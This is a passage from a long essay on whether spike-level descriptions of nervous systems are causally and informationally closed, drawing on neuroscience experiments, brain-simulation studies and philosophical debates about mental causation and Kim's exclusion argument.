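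*A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which slow waves of activity crossed a gap of up to 400 micrometres in severed tissue, where no synapse could carry them. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) reports that the two halves of a cut slice influenced each other's rhythm until the researchers rotated one half, which misaligned the fields. Hunt and MacIver also treat fields as the main medium of the brain's computation, but the evidence for that is much thinner. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit any large-scale currents, and the monkeys' vision did not suffer. Hunt and MacIver reply that the metal would not have disrupted the relevant fields, which permeate the tissue.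 If they are right, the experiment was a poor test of their view, but it still doesn't support it.

Fakharian, Taeckens and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum*, measured a very fast interaction between neurons while marmosets moved their eyes. A spike in one Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum, raised a nearby Purkinje cell's firing rate by about 26 spikes per second after half a millisecond and reset the timing of that neighbour's next spikes. If the increase lasted a full millisecond, it would add one spike in the neighbour for about every 40 in the first cell, similar to the effect of a single connection in London and colleagues' experiment.

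These fast fields probably don't carry information that is missing from the spikes. The field effect of a Purkinje cell's spike follows from the spike and the positions of the two cells, which stay fixed. Slower fields come from the combined currents of many neurons, and most of those currents are responses to earlier spikes. A simulation of spikes would have to include these influences as extra connections between neighbouring cells, but it would not have to calculate the field.

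### ATP, adenosine and glia

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) collected many of the chemical influences on neurons that a description in terms of spikes leaves out. Her best example is ATP, the molecule that cells use to store and deliver energy, which also affects spiking in several ways. Their speeds suggest where each belongs:

| What ATP does | Speed | Likely kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks down outside cells into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes animals sleepy | Hours, for sleepiness | Setting |
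| Carries waves of calcium between astrocytes, a type of glia, which then affect neurons | Seconds | Setting, one for each patch of tissue |
| Supplies the material for cyclic AMP, which changes how a neuron responds to later stimuli | Less than a second | Hidden signal, unless earlier spikes determine it |
| Through cyclic AMP, alters calcium inside a neuron and so how much transmitter it releases | Immediate | Hidden signal, unless earlier spikes determine it |

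Critics of the idea that brains have software cite this list because each new influence seems to require more variables, each with its own causes. ATP levels, for example, depend on blood flow, and the speed at which ATP spreads depends on temperature. An exact forecast would face this regress. But the list shows that ATP can influence spikes, not how many bits it would add to a forecast that already uses earlier spikes. Much of the brain's ATP is used to pump ions back after spikes and synaptic signals, and neurons often make cyclic AMP in response to transmitters released by other neurons. Both therefore depend partly on past activity, though how much is an open question. Among the cases considered here, the two fast effects are the best candidates for hidden signals.

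### Measuring closure in recordings

We could settle these questions by measuring the leak. Barnett and Seth proposed applying dynamical independence, their general version of closure, to neural recordings. But such a test compares the higher level only with whatever lower level was recorded. If we recorded 1,000 neurons, a leak of zero would mean that we could predict the future of some grouping of them from its own past, and that knowing the activity of the individual neurons would not improve the prediction. We would not learn whether knowing about ATP or ion channels would improve it.

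In *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility*, Yu, Leighton and Lynn (2025) used a recording of 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse as it ran along a virtual track. They described the state of the population by the neuron that had fired most recently. Their algorithm then merged neurons step by step to keep as much irreversibility as possible, meaning the difference between the activity played forwards and backwards. With ten groups left, nearly every group was active at its own part of the track, although the algorithm had no information about the mouse's position. The groups are a useful summary of what the neurons do, but preserving irreversibility does not ensure closure. Merging all the neurons into one group gives a closed level with no irreversibility, and groups that preserve the flow of activity along the track may still not be closed.

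Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, discusses another analysis, which estimated how much of one neuron's activity follows from simple dependencies on a few other neurons at the same moment. The estimates were more than 90% in mouse recordings and 62% in the worm. These high figures describe simultaneous activity, not how well future activity can be predicted. Dehghani also shows that a simple relation at a coarse level need not reflect a simple mechanism. His model neuron has two branches with three inputs each, and a branch contributes only when all three of its inputs are active. A model that merely adds up the effects of the inputs captures 55% of the information that the six inputs carry about firing. After two rounds of coarse-graining, a model of the same type captures 99% of the remaining information, partly because coarse-graining has discarded the interactions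 that such a model cannot represent.

Unrecorded neurons can also make a leak look larger than it is. Suppose we record ten neurons and the electric field around them, and the field improves our forecasts of their spikes. The field may be acting on the neurons, but it also reflects the activity of thousands of neurons that we did not record, some of which send signals to our ten. If we recorded those neurons too, the field might not improve the forecasts. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that they recorded about 5% of the neurons in the area they studied. Unmeasured molecules can make a leak look smaller than it is, because a measured leak includes only the effects of details that were recorded.

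Measuring even one small influence on one neuron takes a lot of data. In one neuron that London and colleagues studied, a small pulse raised the chance of a spike within 5 milliseconds by 0.4 percentage points. A neuron that fires twice per second has a 1% chance of firing in any 5 milliseconds, and we would need more than 5,000 pulses to detect a rise to 1.4% with confidence. At one pulse every 200 milliseconds, this takes nearly 20 minutes. To measure how much such physical details affect the higher-level description, we would also need to know how the influences combine.

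### Is it only noise to the computation?

Someone who thinks the brain runs software can accept that all these details affect firing and still doubt that they matter. Perhaps ATP shifts some spikes by a millisecond or adds a few, but the brain still computes the same thing because many of its neurons are redundant. In that case, leaving ATP out of a simulation would only remove a source of error.

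The defender is right that something can influence firing without having a role in the computation, and London and colleagues' results make the reply plausible for some of the cortex. But the claim is now about a coarser level than spikes, such as population firing rates, and that level must also be closed. In the cerebellum it probably isn't. Fakharian and colleagues studied pairs of inhibitory neurons that send signals to the same Purkinje cell. When the two fired within 1 millisecond of each other, their effects added up to a deep inhibition followed by a rebound. When they fired 2 to 4 milliseconds apart, the effects partly cancelled. A description based on firing rates would not distinguish the two cases.

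Irregular firing is also weak evidence of noise. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011) describes a model whose output neurons follow an exact rule with no randomness, yet their spikes look almost perfectly random. In real neurons, some apparent noise comes from behaviour that the experimenter didn't track. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the whisker area of the cortex in mice that were feeling objects (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). More than 70% of the spikes came within millisecond-scale windows after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. These results don't contradict those of London and colleagues, who expected precise timing in response to rapidly changing stimuli, but they show that one cannot call a neuron's variability noise without knowing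 what the animal was doing.

To find out whether a detail is noise, an experimenter could replace it with random variation in living tissue. For ATP or a neuropeptide, this would mean randomising when the molecule arrives without changing the amount. The mutant worms come closest to this test, but their mutation blocks most of the release instead of randomising it. The worm results show that worms use these signals, but not whether the signals' timing carries any information that the neurons' earlier activity does not.

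## Simulations of nervous systems that leave detail out

Modellers can easily leave out of a simulation a molecule whose arrival would be hard to randomise in living tissue. If a model of a circuit contains no ATP and still behaves like the real circuit, we may not need to track ATP to predict that behaviour. But the model could match the circuit for the wrong reasons. It could also fail because the modeller gave a synapse the wrong strength, even if the missing detail is unimportant.

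### Scale separation

One reason to expect such models to work is scale separation, in which larger or slower processes are not sensitive to smaller or faster ones. This can happen when the two differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. In a laser, for example, physicists can predict how the patterns of light grow and decay without following individual atoms. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a particular brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) assume that the brain has a level with this kind of separation, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain. They define a simulation as reproducing a system's outward results, and an emulation as also reproducing its internal causal dynamics at some level of description.

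Sandberg and Bostrom name turbulence as a case with no scale separation. Eddies come in every size, so there is no gap below which one can ignore the smaller ones. Engineers can still predict flows without tracking molecules, because molecules are far smaller than any eddy. A brain could likewise have scale separation at one level and lack it at another.

Scale separation often produces closure or near-closure, but it is not the only cause. In the two-chamber container, the count changes at the same moment a molecule jumps, and the count is closed because the molecules are interchangeable.

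The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought it might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. They set aside whether a copy would be conscious.

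### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Lobsters have a pyloric rhythm like the one that Marder's group warmed in crabs. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron at a nearly fixed voltage, and five or six versions of each neuron. They then ran every combination:

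5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of these circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose features were all within 10% of one chosen circuit's, most synapses varied over the whole range.

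This is a quantitative example of multiple realisability, but the settings still matter. Almost 98% of the combinations failed, and circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms. Because the settings have to work in combination, a model built from the average strength of each synapse across many animals might not work at all.

Circuits that produce the same rhythm can also respond differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons can shift the timing of its bursts and so reveal the strengths of individual connections. Prinz and colleagues note that the pyloric circuit produces other patterns when exposed to neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond. Fewer model circuits might work if they also had to produce those patterns.

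### How large a network can stand in for one neuron?

The lobster models treat each neuron as a single compartment with one voltage. Cortical neurons are more complicated because they receive thousands of inputs along branching dendrites that process signals locally. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network must be to turn the same inputs into the same spikes.

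An artificial neural network with a single hidden unit almost perfectly mimicked an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. The network used the previous 80 milliseconds of input. Mimicking a detailed model of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which consists of thousands of equations, took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the detailed model spiked and one in which it did not, this network assigned a higher chance of a spike to the first 99.1% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the detailed model's voltage.

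Most of this complexity comes from NMDA receptors. The current through one of these receptors depends on the local voltage in the dendrite, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that one hidden layer was enough after the researchers removed the receptors. The number of layers needed also depends on what we want to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003 to match a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate, which is coarser than the timing of each spike.

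The network has no ion channels and predicts spikes only from the recent history of the inputs. Given that history, the state of each channel evidently adds little to the forecast. This supports the idea that spikes are nearly closed with respect to channels, if closure is defined so that both forecasters see the inputs. But Beniaguev and colleagues mimicked a set of equations, not a recorded cell. If the equations omit something that matters in living tissue, such as an electric field, a perfect mimic omits it too.

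The size of the network also doesn't prove that simpler neuron models must fail. The researchers used random inputs, and the neuron's own dynamics may be richer than anything the brain uses. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the research centre where the work took place, leaves this to future studies. Human neurons do seem harder to mimic than rat neurons. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer networks on models of 12 rat and 12 human neurons. The networks scored 99.68% to 99.76% for the rat neurons and 99.28% to 99.57% for the human ones, on the same measure that gave Beniaguev and colleagues' network 99.1%.

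Small errors could also add up when many such networks are connected. London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike causes about 28 more. If so, a simulated cortex made of very accurate networks would soon differ from the original in its individual spikes, though it could still match the original's firing rates or behaviour.

### Fly brains built from the wiring diagram

Models of the fruit fly leave out much more detail. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons, all as identical integrate-and-fire units. The wiring diagram supplied the number of synapses between each pair, and a separate program predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Every other value came from earlier work, except the effect of a single synapse on voltage. The model leaves out the neurons'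 shapes, their different receptors, direct electrical contacts, neuropeptides that act at a distance and the animal's internal state.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions:

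| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most types do not lift the proboscis, though, so predicting "no lift" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do lift it. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

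Some of the correct predictions would have been hard to guess from the diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

The model's errors also suggest which details it is missing. One neuron type, Phantom, makes flies extend the proboscis, but it did not do so in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. The missing detail is probably background activity. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the researchers reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides,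 the effect resembled silencing Usnea altogether, so the model is probably missing a neuropeptide.

For most of the neurons tested, shape and chemistry were not needed to predict whether a fly would begin to feed. This is a coarse prediction, and Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the level of individual spikes is closed.

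### The right answer from the wrong mechanism

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, with 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They trained these values until the network could judge motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, so comparing the network with recordings from 26 earlier studies was an independent test.

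Training produced 50 models with different values. Some real neurons respond more to brightening and others to dimming. The typical prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32 neuron types whose preference was known. Models with random values also predicted these preferences well, so the wiring accounts for most of that success. They did poorly at predicting which neurons respond to motion in a particular direction. Predicting that required training.

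In a real fly, the neuron T4c responds to upward motion. Even after training, only some of the 50 models reproduced this. In others, T4c preferred downward motion or had no preferred direction.

| T4c's preference in the model | Average error on the motion task |
| --- | --- |
| Upward, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The downward models did the task almost as well, with an error only 0.4% higher, but by a different mechanism. Two of the neurons that feed into T4c had also swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. The mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the network's judgements of motion alone, so a match in output is weak evidence about the internal mechanism. Recording even one neuron can add a lot, since selecting the models in which T4c prefers upward motion was enough to get both of its inputs right.

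Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much they could simplify the neurons. The predictions were no worse when the four subtypes of T4 shared one set of values and the subtypes of T5 shared another. But they were as poor as with random values when all excitatory types shared one set, all inhibitory types another and the few mixed types a third. This kind of test can show directly which differences between neurons a model can ignore, though this one covered only one task.

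### Fitted values can hide missing details

A fitted value can also compensate for a detail that the modeller left out. Suppose neuron A affects neuron B through a synapse that adds 5 units of input and an electrical contact that adds 2. A model with no electrical contacts can match the recordings if we set the synapse's strength to 7. Its predictions will be correct until something changes one pathway but not the other. For example, a drug that blocks the synapse would leave 2 units of input in the animal and none in the model.

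A model with few adjustable values has less room to do this, which is a strength of Shiu and colleagues' model. Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its connections and its task alone. The reconstructed activity correlated with the original at 0.85 when neurons had 10% of the possible connections, but at 0.38 when they had 80%. When the researchers also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

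A simulation of a few seconds can also look accurate while holding a slowly changing chemical such as adenosine constant, even if adenosine greatly alters activity the next day. Synapse strengths are fixed in Shiu and colleagues' model, so it cannot learn, however well it predicts a feeding reflex. Accuracy over a few seconds is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain memory, sleep or mood, where slow chemical signals are most likely to matter.

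### The state of brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field 17 years after the roadmap. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, is a co-author. The report covers models of the worm that reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, models of the whole fly brain, and human-scale simulations built mainly to test whether computers can run them. It scores models on ten dimensions, and none does well on all of them. Most models still omit neuromodulation.

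Researchers have argued for years about what to conclude from attempts to simulate the worm. An essay on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* website describes the sceptics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm, even though the worm's wiring diagram is decades old. They also cite the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and missed several of its original goals. The author replies that the field now has far richer data and reconstructed insect brains. Neither side's evidence settles whether brains have scale separation. A wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the synapses or the properties of each neuron, so a worm model could fail simply because nobody has measured them.

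Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their candidates include glia, neuromodulators and particular proteins. They propose to find out by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animals, using worms, young zebrafish and flies. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

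### What a decisive simulation would measure

A decisive test would compare two models with each other as well as with an animal. To find out whether a neuropeptide matters, for example, we could fit one model that includes its concentration and one that doesn't to half of an animal's recordings, then use both to forecast the other half. If a neuron spikes when the detailed model gave a spike a probability of 0.6 and the simpler one gave it 0.5, the detailed model gains log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits on that event. The average gain over all events, including the losses, estimates the information leak. A poor detailed model can miss a real leak, and a poor simpler model can make a leak appear where there is none.

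The level to be predicted has to be chosen in advance, because the neuropeptide might improve forecasts of spikes but not of firing rates or behaviour. The test also has to include interventions, such as silencing neurons, since a fitted value can compensate for a missing detail until something disturbs the circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise want emulations judged on their responses to controlled perturbations and on behaviour in a body, not only on predicted activity. Part of such a test exists in the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, from Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, which scores forecasts of single-cell activity across the whole brain.

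No model will predict every spike, so the test needs a standard for what counts as close enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model is practically indistinguishable from another possible run of the same brain. One could estimate this noise by showing an animal the same stimulus many times, while tracking its behaviour so as not to mistake variation caused by its movements for noise.

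Finally, the recordings would have to last long enough to include learning and sleep. In 2025, the best recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system. They usually lasted minutes to hours and took 1 to 30 readings per second, too few to distinguish individual spikes. Sensors existed for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals involved, so researchers could not yet run the full test even on a worm.

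## Whether a higher level can be a cause in its own right

Suppose someone found a level of the brain with no information leak at all. A philosopher could accept the finding and still hold that this level never causes anything, because the neurons or molecules beneath it do all the work. The best-known case for this view is the exclusion argument of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. We can apply it to a thirsty man who reaches for a glass:

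1. Suppose that his wanting a drink causes his arm to move.
2. Physics is causally closed, so the movement has a sufficient physical cause. The obvious candidate is the brain state on which his wanting supervenes.
3. The wanting is not the same thing as that brain state, because a different brain state could have realised the same want.
4. If an event has one sufficient cause, it doesn't have a second, distinct one as well, except in rare coincidences, such as two gunmen hitting a victim at the same instant.
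5. The brain state is therefore the only cause, and the wanting is idle. To keep the wanting as a cause, we would have to drop step 3 and identify it with the brain state.

Philosophers call the fourth step the exclusion principle. The argument also applies to things other than minds. When a computer runs c = a + b, its voltages at one moment are sufficient to cause its voltages at the next, so by the same reasoning the value of a never causes the value of c.

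The usual argument for the closure of physics, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), is that physicists have never needed a separate mental event to explain a physical one. The exclusion principle has weaker support. According to *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim thought it "seems absurd" for a mental and a physical cause each to be sufficient for the same action. Others call it an intolerable coincidence that two causes should converge every time someone acts. But a coincidence requires independent causes. Either gunman could have fired without the other, whereas the man's brain state could not have occurred without the want that it realises. List and Menzies make this point in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. It removes one reason for the principle but doesn't explain what the want contributes.

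### Fodor's special sciences

In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the independence of the "special sciences", such as economics and psychology. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Money can also be shells, banknotes or signatures on cheques, and these have no interesting physical property in common. A physical description of every payment would be an endless list, so physical categories could not replace economic ones.

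This is a strong argument that the want and the brain state are different, but it doesn't refute the exclusion principle, because each payment is still a physical event with physical causes. Kim also used the variety of realisers to argue against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we can't learn about nephrite by testing jadeite, and "jade" is a poor category for scientific laws. Kim thought the same would be true of pain if very different physical states realised it.

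The formal results show when this objection succeeds. A group of lower-level states supports a higher-level law if, for each other group, all its members have the same probability of leading to it. This is Kemeny and Snell's condition for lumpability. Jadeite and nephrite differ in density, so grouping them as "jade" doesn't work for predicting weight. Shells and banknotes can fall under one law about spending if people treat them alike. Fodor admitted in 1997 that he didn't know why such different physical things should obey one law. Closure gives part of an answer, since physical differences stop mattering when molecules are interchangeable or gates restore their signals.

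### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo challenged the exclusion principle in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains, we could say that the target's red colour caused her to peck or that its scarlet did. The second claim is too specific, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo calls the red colour more proportional to the effect.

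Yablo makes the idea precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, where one candidate cause x "screens off" another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Red screens off scarlet, since Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Similarly, if a man would still have winced had a different brain state realised his pain, the pain screens off the actual brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

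Yablo also explains why the two candidates don't compete. Being red is part of being scarlet, just as drinking the hemlock was part of Socrates's guzzling it, and a whole doesn't make its parts irrelevant. However, *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that minds and brains are not related as colours are to their shades. A shade belongs to only one colour, for example, but a person's total brain state might realise both a pain and a belief. The objection weakens Yablo's explanation but not the screening-off test, which depends only on what would have happened if things had been different.

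A more serious problem is that proportionality seems too strict a requirement on causes. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity X that controls a quantity Y, where setting X to 3 or to 22 makes Y equal 6. Setting X to 3 causes Y to be 6, even though 22 would have done so too. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, therefore treats the claim about scarlet as true but less informative than the claim about red. This seems right, and it means that proportionality helps us choose an explanation but doesn't rule out the brain state as a cause.

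### When one level excludes the other

According to List and Menzies, a property F made a difference to an effect G if and only if G occurs in all relevantly similar situations with F and in none without it. Suppose a drug cures an illness at 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 did not, because 100 would not have cured the patient, and neither did taking exactly 150, because 200 would also have worked.

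We can apply the test to a pigeon that sees a crimson card, taking the relevantly similar situations to be those in which the trainer draws another card from the same box:

| Pigeon pecks at | Cards in the box | Did red make the difference? | Did crimson make the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any red | Crimson, scarlet, blue | Yes | No |
| Only crimson | Crimson, scarlet, blue | No | Yes |
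| Any red | Crimson, blue | Yes | Yes |

In the top row the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call downwards exclusion. In the middle row the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. This is upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind. In the bottom row neither excludes the other. List and Menzies prove that this happens exactly when the higher-level property passes the test and the effect would not occur in the nearest situations, if there are any, where something else realised that property. On this account the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and one has to examine a system to find out whether it holds there.

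The table also shows a weakness, because removing the scarlet cards changes whether crimson counts as a cause, even though the pigeon and the card in front of it are the same. List and Menzies accept that someone has to decide which situations are relevantly similar. Following Woodward, they think this decision depends on context and on the science concerned. So a verdict that one level excludes another is incomplete without a list of the alternatives, much as a claim of approximate closure is incomplete without the conditions it covers.

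List and Menzies's main example comes from Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes what the animal intends to reach for. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would choose, and was right 67.5% of the time. Many different sequences of spikes give the same average rate. List and Menzies argue that if the actual sequence had not occurred, another one realising the same intention would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the target. They conclude that the intention made the difference to the monkey's action, rather than the particular sequence.

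The experiment doesn't show that the intention excludes the spike sequence as a cause. A program that uses only average firing rates can't reveal whether the timing of spikes matters, and this one was wrong about a third of the time. Fakharian and colleagues found that in the cerebellum, shifting the timing between two neurons by a few milliseconds changes their effect on a third. To show that the intention does exclude the spike sequence, researchers would have to keep the firing rates fixed, change the timing and see whether the monkey still reached for the same target.

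Even when downwards exclusion succeeds, it rules out only one lower-level state as the thing that made the difference, not the lower level as a whole. In the pigeon's case, List and Menzies compare "red or not" with "crimson or not". If we replace "crimson or not" with a variable that records the exact shade, and add a list of the shades that lead to pecking, the lower-level account leaves nothing out. Woodward makes this point about the scarlet target.

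### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward says we may replace many lower-level variables with a few higher-level ones when two conditions hold. The lower-level variables must have some influence on an outcome E, but they must be conditionally irrelevant to E. This means that once we have fixed the higher-level variables by intervention, further interventions on the lower-level variables make no difference to E, provided they leave the higher-level values unchanged. For example, if a pigeon pecks at any red card, changing a card from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to its pecking.

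This condition is the causal counterpart of information closure. Suppose that E is the next state of the higher level, Z = f(X), and that x and x′ are two lower-level states with the same higher-level value. Conditional irrelevance then requires

P(next Z | do(X = x)) = P(next Z | do(X = x′)).

If the lower level is a Markov chain that covers the whole system, putting the system into state x has the same consequences as finding it there. We can then remove the "do" from the equation, which becomes the condition for strong lumpability.

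We can also write the condition in bits. Let an experimenter hold the higher level at one value and choose at random among the lower-level states that share it. The lower level is conditionally irrelevant if, for every higher-level value,

I(next Z; X as set | Z) = 0.

Atay and colleagues define closure by the same formula, but with X observed instead of set. In the three-state chain where a and b are merged, the experimenter's choice between a and b carries no information about the next value if both move to c with probability 0.3. If b moves to c with probability 0.6 instead, and the experimenter is equally likely to choose a or b, the choice carries about 0.07 bits.

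A level can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, for the same reasons that prediction differs from control. A hidden common cause, such as the timer behind the two lamps, can make a level closed even though its variables don't cause one another. A level whose closure depends on memory can also fail the test of conditional irrelevance.

Whether a detail is conditionally irrelevant also depends on the outcome in question. Moderate warming, for example, changes the speed of the crab's stomach rhythm but not the order of firing. A detail can also be irrelevant within a system but essential to its existence. Woodward notes that the equations of fluid flow would fail if the forces that hold molecules together were different enough, even though we can use the equations without knowing about those forces.

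Woodward claims only that under these conditions a higher-level explanation is no worse than a lower-level one. He is right not to claim more, since two forecasters with the same information can only tie. The higher-level explanation can still have a large practical advantage. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, even though he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained it by finding the few factors on which it depends.

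Woodward also expects many higher levels to be only partly independent. He thinks that facts about neurons probably matter to behaviour even when the psychological facts are fixed, and that if so, the best explanation mixes the two levels. *Autonomy generalised* allows for this by defining autonomy so that a level can be autonomous with respect to some lower-level details and not others. This definition fits the biological evidence better than a choice between full autonomy and none.

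Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Both the man's want and his brain state can meet this condition, so the exclusion principle is false for causes in this sense. His want is a cause because changing it would change what his arm does, whatever is happening in his neurons.

### Is the lower level closed?

Kim's argument assumes that physics is causally closed. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that in crystals, computers and living things the lower level is not causally closed by itself. The laws that govern atoms are the same in every direction, but a crystal's structure is not, because its atoms sit in regular rows. Vibrations of these rows behave like particles, called phonons, and physicists must include such structural effects to derive how well the crystal conducts electricity. Ellis concludes that "the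 real causally closed system comprises both those levels". He makes a similar claim about computers, where the algorithm determines which way electrons go, and about organisms, where conditions at higher levels keep changing what the molecules can do.

Reductionists answer that the lower level consists of a state as well as laws. A pencil balanced on its point obeys laws that favour no direction, yet it falls in one because it was leaning slightly that way. Likewise, the full state of a crystal includes the position of every atom, and therefore the rows they form. The physicist Sean Carroll adds in *Downward Causation* (Preposterous Universe) that the physics of atoms and forces already has as many equations as unknowns. A separate influence from a higher level would add further conditions, and in general nothing could satisfy them all.

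The coins show how a higher level can appear in a rule without adding anything to the lower one. Suppose the player turns over both coins whenever the number of heads is even. We can't predict the left coin's next state from its current state alone, and the natural way to state the rule uses the number of heads. But we can also state the whole rule without that number, by listing what happens to each pair: HH becomes TT, TT becomes HH, and HT and TH stay as they are.

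The reductionist answer refutes the claim that the full lower-level state leaves something for the higher level to determine. Ellis is right that a part's behavior can depend on the larger structure, as an electron's path depends on the circuit around it, and that the equations physicists use in practice often take that structure as given. He also points out that no one has established a lowest physical level, which is a problem for Kim. If there is always a finer level, the exclusion principle keeps moving causation down a level without end, so nothing at any level is a cause.

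Carroll is a reductionist, but he doesn't share Kim's conclusion. He regards the atomic and higher-level descriptions as parallel accounts of one world, and treats a higher-level description as equally real if it has its own rules that never mention the atoms. This test is essentially closure, so his defence of mental causes needs a closed or nearly closed description of the mind. If a description falls short, he suggests adding variables until it works on its own. Experiments on nervous systems have not yet shown how many variables that would take.

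### Making a difference and producing an effect

Kim would not accept a defence that treats a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. He took causation to be production, in which the cause generates its effect, and he thought this a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, it is too weak. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but the pill is not the cause.

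Production could instead mean transferring something, such as energy or momentum. This is clearer, but it doesn't favour the lower level. When one billiard ball strikes another, the momentum the first ball loses is the sum of what its molecules lose, so there is one transfer that can be described in two ways. This suggests that step 3 of Kim's argument needs more care. The want may differ from the brain state that realises it on one occasion without being anything extra, just as "one head" differs from HT but is still a fact about the two coins.

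We can use closure and conditional irrelevance to determine which lower-level differences matter to a given outcome, by changing the lower level while holding the higher level fixed. We cannot do the reverse, because supervenience means that the higher level cannot change while the whole lower level stays fixed. No experiment could therefore show that the higher level adds any causal influence of its own.

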